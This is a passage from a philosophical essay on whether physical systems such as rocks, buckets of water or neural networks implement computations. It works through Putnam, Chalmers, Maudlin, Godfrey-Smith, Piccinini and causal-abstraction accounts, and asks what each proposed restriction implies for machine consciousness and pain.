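Together these arguments give the functionalist an uncomfortable choice. If implementing a program requires the counterfactuals, then whether a machine is in pain can depend on a rusty chain that nobody pulls or a line of code that never runs. If it does not, rocks count as going through the same sequences of states as conscious programs. For this reason, Colin Klein (2019), in a chapter on Maudlin's paper, connects Olympia with "exploding implementation" arguments like Putnam's. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* grants that a videotape of a life does not carry out a computation, but finds that a problem remains because what a system computes depends on counterfactuals, while whether it is conscious does not seem to.

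Even Maudlin thinks some counterfactuals matter. He discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which scientists cut the connections between a brain's neurons, fit each neuron with a cartridge that stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have, and scatter the neurons across the universe. According to Maudlin, the scattered neurons no longer have the brain's pattern of activity, even though each still fires at the same times. In the intact brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, but with a cartridge attached, B fires whatever A does.

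This counterfactual is also about something that never happens, since A did fire, but it is true because of a connection that was carrying an impulse at the time. Olympia's counterfactuals are true because of machinery that did nothing during the run. A functionalist can therefore require counterfactuals that depend on active connections without requiring ones that depend on idle machinery. Maudlin considers this position himself, and says nothing in his argument counts against a silicon brain, or one made of tanks and pipes, as long as its parts really act on one another in the same pattern as neurons do. He thinks computationalism, by counting idle machinery, has abandoned functionalism's idea that what matters is the causal structure that actually produces behaviour.

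Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep computationalism by building a similar restriction into implementation. On his account, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the program. Extra structure is unnecessary, so a system can implement a program's run on some inputs without implementing its run on others. A robot could still be running the original program on the red square after its unused branches were deleted. The strip of metal between Klara's gears would make no difference either.

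An account like this still has to exclude the arm, which also changes physically as it moves. It could do so by appealing to what the moving parts are disposed to do. When Klara reads a trough, its gears turn one way if the trough is full and another way if it is empty, whereas the arm moves the same way in either case. But on any given run Klara's gears turn only one way, so their disposition to turn the other way goes unused. The dispositional reply therefore still makes consciousness depend on possibilities that never occur, though only those that depend on parts active at the time. I see no version of functionalism that could do without these possibilities and still exclude a recording.

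Rocks also have active parts, since their atoms constantly push and pull on one another. Some suitable grouping of those atoms might have the right pattern, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) doubts that causal and counterfactual constraints are enough to rule this out.

### What each choice costs

The counterfactual requirement excludes a great deal, although critics often treat it as too weak to be worth defending. A system with ten distinguishable states, each of which determines the next, could be rewired into any of 10¹⁰ automata with ten labelled states, because each state could lead to any other or back to itself. If we instead leave the wiring alone and give each state a different label, we can assign the labels in only 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways, which gives at most 0.04 per cent of those automata. For a system with a hundred states, the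 proportion is less than one in 10⁴².

More generally, under the counterfactual requirement, a physical system can implement only a vanishing fraction of the automata it could implement if we were free to rearrange its causal structure. This doesn't contradict Chalmers's theorem about clocks and dials, because his clock has infinitely many states.

The result is more useful to psychology than to ethics. If few systems have the kind of causal structure that a theory of memory requires, the theory is a substantial claim about brains. But 3.6 million automata is still a lot for a system with ten states, and too many for anyone who thinks a system should implement only one or a handful. The count also assumes that the physical system is already an automaton with a definite list of states, which is a big assumption to make about a brain. Moral concern depends on whether any of the remaining automata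 suffers, and even a small fraction could include one that does.

The counterfactual requirement is easy to accept for anyone interested in what a mind can do. Maudlin accepts that intelligence plausibly depends on counterfactuals in a way that a tickle does not, although he doubts that this rescues a computational theory of intelligence. If we slid the strips of metal into Olympia's gears, it would solve the same problem by the same movements, but we would have to say that it was now doing so without intelligence. Still, it is much less strange to say that the strips would remove intelligence than that they would remove a toothache. Wanting something is also largely a matter of what one would do in various circumstances. The requirement is therefore fairly easy to accept for people who think a being matters because it has desires, but needs more explanation from people who think it matters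 because it can feel pain.

Even for the second group, dropping every counterfactual seems worse than keeping the full requirement, because it brings back the conclusion that a rock is in agony and delighted at once. Keeping the full requirement commits them to strange verdicts about rusty chains and severed connections, but these hardly ever affect a decision about a real animal, whose unused connections are mostly intact. Counting only the active parts avoids most of the strange verdicts, so this option has the fewest drawbacks for them if someone can say which parts and which groupings count.

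The choice matters less for Tomasik, because he thinks that consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems and not a further fact about them. He can treat robustness under counterfactuals as one consideration among several, and let R″ count for slightly less than R. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) avoids the choice by keeping a liberal account of implementation and denying that computation is sufficient for a mind. On that view a rock can run any trace without feeling anything, but the program a system runs no longer determines whether the system is in pain.

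## Inputs, outputs and internal parts

Putnam's proof about the rock covers only automata that take no input and give no output. A functionalist can therefore say that a rock does not implement the automaton for pain, because pain tends to cause wincing and rocks don't wince. This is a good answer as long as there are limits on what counts as a wince.

Sprevak distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the requirement that a system have the right inputs and outputs. The weak version requires only a mapping from something physical to the formal inputs and outputs. It excludes hardly anything, because the thin outer layer of a rock is itself an open system that never returns to the same total state. We can group the layer's states as freely as Putnam grouped the rock's, and call some of the groups inputs and others outputs. The strong version requires inputs and outputs of particular physical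 kinds. For example, it rules out a brick wall as a word processor because the wall doesn't take keystrokes or produce text.

The strong version excludes rocks and walls, which removes the most alarming part of the triviality objection. But it doesn't limit what happens between the input and the output.

### From functionalism to behaviourism

Putnam's second result is that any physical system implements every finite-state automaton (FSA) that shares its input-output behaviour. The proof adapts the one about the rock. The system's outputs already match the automaton's, so we only have to label its successive physical states as before, this time working out the labels from the inputs it received as well as the automaton's rules.

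Chalmers uses two machines to show how odd Putnam's result is. One outputs zero for every input. The other calculates whether its input is prime, but it outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the answer. The two machines behave identically, so Putnam's result implies that the first one also tests for primes.

Putnam concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" If having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton, and anything that behaves correctly implements it, then having a mind is just a matter of behaving correctly. Functionalists had meant to offer an alternative to behaviourism. The result is also bad for psychology because, as Sprevak points out, cognitive scientists often agree about people's inputs and outputs but disagree about the processing that connects them.

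As it stands, the proof fails for the same reason as the first one. An automaton with inputs has rules of the form (I, S) → (S′, O), where I is the input, S the current state, S′ the next state and O the output. To implement it, a system must satisfy a strong conditional for every rule:

if the system is in a physical state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this causes it to go into a physical state that maps to S′ and to produce an output that maps to O.

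Putnam's construction covers only the inputs that actually arrived. If the system's internal states come from a clock, they will follow the same order whatever we put in, whereas the prime tester would have done different things with different numbers. Adding more physical states to the groups doesn't solve this, because two series of inputs might leave the system in the same physical state when the automaton's rules require different formal states. We would then have to give one physical state two labels.

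### A record of every input

This last problem disappears if different sequences of inputs always leave the system in different physical states. Chalmers calls a part that guarantees this an input memory. One example is a list of all the inputs so far. He proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every FSA that has the same input-output dependencies as the system, and that it satisfies the strong conditionals in doing so.

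For example, suppose his zero machine keeps a list of its inputs, and we give it the number 91 and then nothing, which counts as a blank input at each later step. Suppose also that the prime tester divides by one prime at a time.

| The zero machine's list | State of the prime tester that we map it to | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Dividing 91 by 2 | 0 |
| 91, blank | Dividing 91 by 3 | 0 |
| 91, blank, blank | Dividing 91 by 5 | 0 |
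| 91, blank, blank, blank | Dividing 91 by 7 | 0 |
| 91, blank, blank, blank, blank | Finished: 91 is not prime | 0 |

If we had put in 97, the list would have begun with 97, and we would have mapped it to a different series of states, ending in "97 is prime". We do this for every possible series of inputs, and use other settings of the dial for any formal states we haven't reached. The zero machine now has the right physical state for every line of the prime tester's rules, although it only adds to a list, and we did the division ourselves when we drew up the table.

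One might object that the list has no effect on the output. Chalmers considers requiring each state to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he isn't sure this would work, because the real prime tester's calculations have no effect on its output either.

Any two people who are disposed to behave in the same way therefore implement the same FSAs, provided that each carries a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. This is hardly a serious restriction. If minds depend on FSAs, the two people are also mentally alike.

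Chalmers adds an argument for the same conclusion without the camera. Suppose a system implements two automata, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the more detailed one implements the simpler one. Plausibly, the system's mental properties come from the simpler automaton, and the extra detail is just a way of carrying it out. But by a standard theorem, any two FSAs with the same input-output dependencies implement a common simpler automaton that also has them. It follows that two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. For the prime tester, the common automaton has a single state and always outputs zero, so by this principle all the division is irrelevant detail. Chalmers concludes that we must give up either the principle or the idea that minds depend on FSAs.

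In 1981 Ned Block described a giant lookup table, an extreme case of a system that gets only the behaviour right. It is a branching list with a prepared output for every possible series of inputs. A real table would be finite, so it would fail the strong conditionals where it ends, but Chalmers notes that a human being with a finite lifetime may be no better off. He is troubled by the idea that even an infinite lookup table would be as conscious as we are.

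### Accepting the collapse

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026), defends input-output functionalism, on which systems with the same input-output properties have the same mental properties, whatever connects the input to the output. His test case is "Blockhead", a human body whose brain has been replaced by a computer with an enormous number of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the row of the open sheet whose first column matches the current sensory signals. It sends the signals in the second column to the muscles, then opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Most functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, but Pelczar says that its mind would be just like yours.

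To support his view, Pelczar points out that we attribute beliefs and desires to explain behaviour, and that the brain's input-output features are most directly responsible for behaviour. He adds that natural selection favours a way of wiring a brain mainly because of the behaviour it produces. Both points are fair, but thinking could still depend partly on how the brain produces that behaviour. Pelczar recognises this, and replies that nobody has given a good reason why the wiring should matter. Some critics say that looking everything up is too inefficient to count as intelligence. He answers that we can imagine beings whose brains are far more efficient than ours, and their existence wouldn't mean that we don't think.

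Pelczar treats experience separately, and claims only that the laws of nature tie it to input-output properties. He imagines a switch that replaces someone's visual cortex with spreadsheets that have the same inputs and outputs. If flipping the switch back and forth made the person's visual experience vanish and return, they would still believe that nothing had changed, which Pelczar thinks is impossible for anyone sane and sober. The argument assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, which they do only if beliefs are input-output properties. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on internal wiring doesn't have to accept that assumption.

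On this view, the prime tester is just the zero machine, and no being could suffer without some disposition to show it, even if only in the nerves leading out of its brain. People who care about pain because of how it feels will find that hard to accept. Pelczar acknowledges that nearly all experts are more conservative. He also notes that building a Blockhead would take more resources than the universe contains, and expects the practical cases to be artificial neural networks that match a brain's inputs and outputs by other means.

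### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers wants internal organisation to matter, and he thinks FSAs fail because each of their states is a single label with no structure. Brains have billions of parts that affect one another. He therefore proposes the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of components, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ]. Each component has a finite number of possible values, and a rule determines its next value from the components' current values and any inputs.

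One very small CSA has two components, each either 0 or 1, which swap values at every step.

| State of the CSA | Next state | The same rule written as an FSA |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 0] | P leads to P |
| [0, 1] | [1, 0] | Q leads to R |
| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | R leads to Q |
| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | T leads to T |

The two versions do the same thing, and in general a finite CSA can't compute anything that an FSA can't, but they differ in what it takes to implement them. On Chalmers's definition, a physical system implements a CSA if we can divide its internal state into substates, one for each component and each in a distinct physical region, and map these substates onto the components' values so that every rule holds as a strong conditional. This means that whenever the regions are in substates that map to the left-hand side of a rule, and the inputs match, this must cause the regions to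 enter substates that map to the right-hand side and the system to produce the required output.

A wristwatch with a clock and a dial implements the FSA in the right-hand column. It doesn't implement the CSA if we take the clock and the dial as the two regions, because neither affects the other, and the CSA requires each to take the other's value.

CSAs also deal better with the person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. Chalmers had said that such a person has inputs at the visual cortex, which raised the question of how far inwards one may move the boundary. A CSA can have a complex structure without any inputs or outputs, so the person can have a mind because of how the parts of the brain affect one another.

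Chalmers considers a cheat in which every region has its own input memory. In his example, three regions contain the strings a, b and c. When an input I arrives, each region adds it to its own string, so [a, b, c] becomes [aI, bI, cI]. This fails if the first component's next value is supposed to depend on the second component. The first region will contain aI whether the second contained b or something else, so any label we give to aI will be wrong in some cases.

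To avoid this, each region has to record what was in all the others, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Every string then has only one possible history, and we can label it however the rules require. But each string becomes at least three times as long at every step. After 100 steps, the strings are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long, and the system is larger than the known universe. With n components, the size grows by a factor of n at each step, so a system with a billion components would be 10⁸¹ times larger after only nine steps.

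Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex CSA does so because its parts affect one another in the right way. His estimate assumes that a region must grow to hold a longer record. A region that could store unlimited information in ever finer differences of, say, position would not need to grow, but differences that fine would be very easy to disturb, and the strong conditionals require reliability.

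### Which parts are separate

Chalmers concedes that his definition is imperfect, partly because it lets in the exploding systems just described, which can't exist in our universe but are logically possible. He would rather exclude them, and suggests requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition, but he leaves open how to spell this out. One could instead accept that a system so vast contains every computation, as the library in Borges's story contains every possible book. If the right computation logically guaranteed a mind, one would then have to accept the corresponding minds too.

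The definition may also be too strict, because real computers don't always keep each component in its own place. With virtual memory, data can move around the machine while a pointer keeps track of it. But if we dropped the requirement, we could say that the first component of the small CSA above is at 0 when the system is in "P or Q", and that the second is at 0 when it is in "P or R". Anything that implemented the FSA, including a wristwatch, would then implement the CSA. Almost everything that CSAs add therefore depends on what makes two parts separate.

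Sprevak disputes this point in one of his three criticisms of Chalmers. He argues that distinct regions are not necessary, because a machine could store different components as vibrations of different frequencies in the same place, much as AM radio stations share the air. He also argues that they are not sufficient, because we can pick several adjoining regions inside a rock, each an open system, and use Putnam's method to give each one any sequence of states we like. If we treat whatever happens at their shared borders as their inputs and outputs, in the weak sense, the rock as a whole goes through the states of any CSA we choose.

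Sprevak's first point seems right. His second shows less than he claims, because the construction matches the CSA on only one run. He says it is not hard to make the transitions satisfy the strong conditionals, but he doesn't show how. Each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states in the other regions, including combinations that never occur. Chalmers's growth estimate is a reason to think that arbitrary labels can't achieve this in anything the size of a rock.

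Another criticism is that CSAs are not general enough. Chalmers says that we can rewrite any other computational formalism as a CSA and apply his definition to the result. Sprevak replies that the rewriting preserves what a machine computes but distorts how it does so. A Turing machine keeps its control mechanism separate from its tape, and it has to pass through every square between square 1 and square 15,000 to get from one to the other. In a CSA, control and tape become entries in one long list, and any entry can depend directly on any other. We could add the missing distinctions for Turing machines, but other architectures would need different and incompatible ones. This is a problem for a complete theory of implementation, but less of a problem for answering the triviality objection, because the missing distinctions would add conditions for a system to meet and so exclude more systems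 such as rocks.

Sprevak's remaining criticism is that Chalmers doesn't explain what a mapping is. If mappings depended on minds, implementation would too, and computation could not explain minds in non-mental terms. If a mapping is a relation between physical states and mathematical objects, it seems to require that mathematical objects exist. Sprevak accepts that the same difficulty arises for other theories that use mappings, so it is not a special reason to doubt that brains compute.

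### A bucket that sells drinks

The strong version of the input-output requirement excluded the wall because it has no keyboard, but someone could fit one. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that the wall would need little more than that to qualify. In *Online Papers*, an annotated list of his writings, he summarises the problem by saying that a functional description of the usual kind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

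Schiller's argument concerns the transducer layer, the part of a system that connects it to its surroundings, such as the retina in humans. He explains the argument using the example of a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

| State | Coin | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5 cents | 5 cents held | Nothing |
| Empty | 10 cents | 10 cents held | Nothing |
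| 5 cents held | 5 cents | 10 cents held | Nothing |
| 5 cents held | 10 cents | Empty | Coke |
| 10 cents held | 5 cents | Empty | Coke |
| 10 cents held | 10 cents | Empty | Coke and 5 cents |

To turn a bucket of water into this machine, we drop the coins into it. Each coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before and makes a unique pattern of ripples that depends on the coin and the water's previous state. Someone who knew exactly how the water would behave could build a device that monitors the surface. The device would do nothing when it detected the ripples from a single coin or two 5-cent coins. It would release a Coke for the ripples from 5 cents and then 10, or 10 and then 5, and a Coke with change for those from two 10-cent coins. To handle longer sequences of coins, the designer would add more ripple patterns and the response to each.

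The water serves as an input memory because each series of coins leaves it in a different state. Chalmers's theorem required a system that already behaved correctly, but here the device produces the behaviour. Godfrey-Smith claims that the same method could make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent. If so, and if internal states may be grouped freely, the only functional difference between a bucket of water and your brain is that your brain has better input and output devices.

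The obvious reply is that the device, rather than the water, produces the vending machine's behavior. Dropping up to twenty coins can produce over two million different patterns of ripples, and the designer has to use the table to decide the correct response to each. A gust of wind could also produce ripples that are not on the list, so the bucket meets the strong conditionals only if we assume, as Godfrey-Smith does, that the coins are very similar and that we always drop them in the same way. These problems make the bucket a poor vending machine, but a functionalist who says that it isn't one at all, even when it works, has to find something wrong with how we grouped the states of the water.

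Pelczar discusses a case in which surgeons reconnect a man's nerves so that his unchanged brain makes his body act insanely. It is implausible that this drives the man mad, so Pelczar attributes mental properties to a brain because of its own input and output surfaces, however they are connected to a body. Fitting a new device to a bucket of water therefore wouldn't give the water a mind. But the water and the device together form a larger system with its own input and output surfaces. If that system had the input-output properties of a human brain, Pelczar's view implies that it would think.

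Godfrey-Smith thinks that functionalists can resist the argument, but that they must give up some of the autonomy they usually claim for functional description. By autonomy they mean that we can say what a system's states do without saying anything about what they are physically like. This is why they think silicon Martians can have pains. But to exclude the bucket, functionalists need to limit which physical states we may join with an "or", and setting any such limit requires saying something about the physical states. In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith also argues that many philosophers of mind misunderstand how scientists explain a system by its parts. If he is right, giving up some autonomy may do little harm to the sciences of the mind.

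### Swapping one state for another

Schiller proposes a limit of this kind, the swapping constraint. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if both map to that state and we could swap them without changing how the system works. He allows no adjustments to the transducer layer after the swap, because a new list of ripples could make any bucket satisfy the constraint.

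The idea comes from ordinary machines, such as a computer that still runs after we replace a component with a similar but not identical one. In a real drinks machine, the state after one 10-cent coin and the state after two 5-cent coins will differ microscopically, but either could replace the other. According to Schiller, the bucket's states are not interchangeable in this way. The two states have the same label only because we put two different patterns of ripples on the same list. After a swap, he says, the water would produce different outputs that needed a new device.

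This doesn't seem to be true if the swap is exact. Suppose we drop in one 10-cent coin and then replace the bucket's total state with the state it would have had after two 5-cent coins. The next 5-cent coin will produce the ripples that follow three 5-cent coins. Those ripples are already on the list, so the device will correctly release a Coke. It will fail only when we reach the end of the list, which the designer could have made longer. A reviewer asked Schiller whether any two states that map correctly will automatically pass the swapping test. It appears that they will for total states in an idealised bucket.

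The constraint works better if we swap parts of states. Suppose we combine the left half of the water as it is after one 10-cent coin with the right half as it is after two 5-cent coins. Both halves come from states labelled "10 cents held", but the next coin will make ripples that aren't on the list. In a real machine, we could combine the lever as it was on one occasion with the spring as it was on another and still get a Coke. Chalmers gave a similar reason for rejecting the system in which each region kept only its own record, namely that recombining the regions gave the wrong results.

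A swapping test of either kind works only within one system, or between systems built in much the same way. Schiller accepts that it can't be used to determine when a silicon computer and one made of tin cans and string are in the same state, so it can't help us decide whether an octopus's pain is the same state as ours. It could only help show that the octopus's states are not arbitrary groupings.

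Ageing makes it hard to require that parts be interchangeable, even within one system. Schiller compares it to a jigsaw puzzle that slowly becomes waterlogged. The pieces still fit if they have all swollen together, but a dry piece won't fit among wet ones. Similarly, a state of your brain at twenty might not work in your brain at seventy. He replies that an ageing brain may come to implement new computations, and that a brain reorganised after a stroke is a new system, which may run the same computation as before. Unlike a stroke, however, gradual ageing has no event to mark when the change happens. A functionalist could instead require only that parts be interchangeable over short periods. An animal's brain might well meet that requirement from one minute to the next, while the bucket would fail it after a couple of coins.

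## Restrictions on which physical states count

Under the swapping constraint, two physical states may share a label only if either could replace the other. A more obvious proposal is that only similar states may share a label. This would exclude Putnam's state a, which groups together minutes of a rock's history that have nothing in common except the label. But the proposal needs an account of similarity that doesn't depend on what we happen to find similar.

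### Natural states

David Lewis offered an account of this kind. Any collection of things shares some property, if only that of belonging to the collection. But Lewis held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, meaning that they make things genuinely alike and appear in the basic laws of physics. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones have to be. Being hotter than 20 degrees has a fairly short definition, but the definition of Putnam's state a is enormous because it lists total states of the rock, each of which specifies every particle.

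Lewis used natural properties to answer another of Putnam's arguments, that nothing settles what our words refer to because we could shuffle their referents and leave every true sentence true. The trick behind that argument, which logicians call Push-Through, also works for computation, as *Computation in Context* explains. If a physical system has as many types of state as an automaton, we can pair them off in any way we like and define one physical state as "leading to" another whenever the automaton's rules connect their partners. The physical states then have the automaton's structure, but only because we invented a relation to fit it. Lewis would reply in both cases that some assignments are better than others because they use more natural properties and relations.

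Applied to implementation, the rule would require all physical states with the same label to form a fairly natural group. This rules out the rock and the bucket of water as implementations of any complicated automaton. It may still allow some trivial cases, such as a digital watch that implements Putnam's two-state automaton when we map odd minutes to A and even minutes to B. Those groups may be quite natural, since a single component in the watch might distinguish them. But nobody is troubled by a watch that implements a two-state automaton.

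Lewis's account doesn't remove Chalmers's doubt that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, because it gives an ordering and no line. We can agree that temperature is far more natural than Putnam's a without knowing how natural a group has to be before it counts. The states of an ordinary computer fall somewhere in between, since a stored 1 may be an electric charge in one component and a magnetised patch in another. If we set the standard high enough to be sure of excluding rocks, we may exclude laptops too. (One could also use the ordering without a line, and give less natural mappings less weight.)

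The rule could also bring back chauvinism. If it required all pains to form one natural group, an octopus would feel pain only if its brain states physically resembled ours, as the brain-state theory implies. Functionalists can avoid this by applying the rule to each system separately. The octopus's states and ours would each have to fall into natural groups, but the octopus's groups needn't physically resemble ours as long as they are organised in the same way.

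But even within a single brain, the right groups of physical states may look unnatural. Suppose that each neuron takes part in many different states, and that being hungry corresponds to a large set of firing patterns with no obvious feature in common when described neuron by neuron. The set may still be simple under some other description. Artificial neural networks, where researchers can inspect every unit, do store information in this way.

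### Mechanisms and their functions

Piccinini's mechanistic account restricts which physical systems count as computers. According to *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* (2012), he explains physical computers by their component parts, the parts' functions and their organisation. On his account, a computer is an object whose function is to compute, and computing means manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to rules. A vehicle is whatever carries the values in a computation, such as a voltage. It is medium-independent if the rules depend only on differences between vehicles, so that gears or water levels would work equally well.

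A rock fails the first requirement because it has no part whose function is to be in state a and then in state b. Piccinini means "function" in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. In a reply to a reader of his blog post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, he explained that such functions are contributions to the goals of organisms, so a physical process computes only if it is usable.

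A system that has a function can also compute wrongly. The *Review of Physical Computation*, which discusses Piccinini's book, lists this among the things he expects a theory of computation to explain. A calculator with a faulty circuit that gives 7 as the sum of 3 and 3 has made a mistake, because its function is to add. The simple mapping account doesn't allow for mistakes, because whatever the calculator does, it perfectly implements some automaton that does the same. *Computation in Context* gives the similar example of a robot on an obstacle course. Whatever path the robot takes, it has implemented some route-finding program that takes that path. This matters for pain because a person can feel pain in an amputated hand, and describing this as a malfunction of the pain system requires an account that allows for errors.

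The mechanistic account allows systems made of any material to compute, but it may be chauvinist in excluding systems that serve no organism's goals. Suppose computational functionalism is true, and a computer is running a program sufficient for agony when the last organism that could use it dies. The computer no longer contributes to any organism's goals, so if computing requires such a contribution, it has stopped computing and the agony should end too, although nothing inside the machine has changed. This is at least as odd as Olympia's toothache stopping when a chain rusts, because the chain is part of Olympia, while the organism was never part of the computer.

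Piccinini could reply that past contributions are enough, or that he is defining computation, not consciousness. The second reply is fair, but it means a functionalist can't simply use his definition to decide which things feel pain. Functions explain well why we call a calculator a computer but not a rock, but it is less clear why a process would have to be useful to anyone in order to hurt.

### The same information

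A more recent restriction is based on information, with no direct appeal to purposes. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini summarise their 2024 book, which defends what they call the robust mapping account. The account's central requirement, physical-computational equivalence, is that as a system changes, its physical states must carry the same information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map onto, "neither more nor less".

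This restriction might rule out the bucket that sells drinks. The ripples in the water carry information about which coins went in, which the state "10 cents held" leaves out. The mapping fails because the water carries more information about the computation's history than that state does. A real drinks machine avoids this problem because its lever ends up in the same position after one 10-cent coin as after two 5-cent coins.

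But real machines also keep faint traces of their past. The lever, for example, might be slightly warmer if it has just moved twice. Anyone who applies the requirement therefore has to say how finely to describe the physical states, or how long a trace may last. This seems more manageable than defining naturalness, since a trace that fades before it affects the next step is different from one the device depends on, as in the bucket.

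Anderson and Piccinini (2017), in *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, had already argued against the strongest forms of pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. They thought the more modest forms amounted to little more than pointing out causal similarities between physical processes and the most primitive computing processes. In their book, they conclude that robust mappings rule out even the claim that every physical system implements at least one computation.

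The information requirement isn't limited to a particular material, such as neurons or silicon, so an octopus or a Martian could satisfy it. But Anderson and Piccinini also argue that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computation. On their view, a silicon Martian might perform all the same computations as a person in pain and still lack the qualities needed to feel pain. That would be a reason to doubt computational functionalism itself, but a functionalist can adopt the information requirement without accepting their view of consciousness.

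In *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, a commentary on the book, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski doubts that medium-independence has the special role it is given there, because medium-independent properties exist at every scale. If he is right, medium-independence helps to explain why an octopus isn't excluded but does little to exclude a rock, so the functions or the information requirement must exclude the rock.

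### Testing a mapping by intervention

If a part of a system plays the role that a mapping gives it, changing that part should change what the system does in the way the computation predicts. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard use this idea to define implementation. They describe both the physical system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. An intervention holds one variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, while the other variables still follow theirs.

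Their main example is the hierarchical equality task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because the objects within each pair match. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the objects within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it.

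A simple circuit solves the task for inputs A₁ to A₄ with three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate takes A₁ and A₂ and outputs B₁, the second takes A₃ and A₄ and outputs B₂, and the third takes B₁ and B₂ and produces the circuit's output, C.

A detailed system L implements a simpler computation H only if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a specified set. Run gives the values that all the variables take, τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. So we can intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the simple computation, and we must get the same answer. The condition resembles the one in the simple mapping account, f(p′) = δ(f(p)), but that one only had to hold for the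 steps that a system actually took.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show how a small neural network can meet this condition. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two rows of four hidden units and an output Y. The first row computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and replaces any negative result with 0. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. The second row computes p − q, q − p, p and q, again replacing negatives with 0. The output adds the first two of these units and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

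Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

We map the first two units of the first row to B₁ = 1 if they are equal and to B₁ = 0 otherwise. We map the last two units to B₂ in the same way, and we map Y = 0 to C = 1. In the table, we check the mapping on two inputs, and then on the first input again while holding the last two units of the first row at 0, which corresponds to holding B₂ at 1 in the circuit.

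| | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) | Input (1, 1, 1, 0) | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit: B₁, B₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Circuit: C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network: first row | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Network: second row | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Network: Y | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C according to the mapping | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network and the circuit agree each time. This agreement depends on the subtraction. If the network added the 0.99 terms, the first input would make Y equal 1.98, and the mapping would give C = 0 when both pairs differ.

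The match covers only values that some input could produce. If we forced the last two units of the first row to both be 1, they would be equal, so B₂ should be 1. With the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the circuit would then give C = 1, but the network's output would be 0.02, which maps to C = 0. One unit computes x₃ − x₄ and the other x₄ − x₃, so no input can make both 1, and the mapping can leave that combination out.

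As with Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata, different parts of the computation correspond to different parts of the system. But networks that learn a task from examples rarely have such a neat correspondence. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an earlier experiment in which Geiger and other researchers looked for the XNOR circuit in a network that had learned hierarchical equality. They couldn't match B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of hidden units, but they found the circuit after rotating the space of a layer's values, which replaces the units with new coordinates that each combine several units. A rule that only the original units count would be chauvinistic about where a system stores its information, because it would exclude a system that seems to use the algorithm.

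Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a translation, a one-to-one redescription of the system's states, before the states are grouped. A system implements a computation if, after some permitted translation, its states can be grouped so that the system matches the computation under interventions. Whether a system implements a given computation therefore depends on which translations are permitted.

They illustrate the danger with a second circuit, in which D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. No part of this circuit compares the second pair. But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. Under this translation, the second circuit implements the first. To hold B₁ at 0, we have to hold D₁ at 0 and also change D₂'s rule so that it ignores the first pair and is 1 only when A₃ and A₄ differ. That is closer to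 rewiring the circuit than to changing the value of one of its parts.

### When every translation is permitted

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on translations, causal abstraction becomes trivial. A neural network implements every algorithm for its task if it meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite strings of text can.
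- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of values that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The first four conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second before training, if we ignore rounding. The fifth, which is easy to overlook, limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem is therefore a descendant of Putnam's second result, that any system implements every automaton that shares its behaviour. Like that result, it threatens to turn functionalism into behaviourism, though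 it doesn't show that a rock implements anything.

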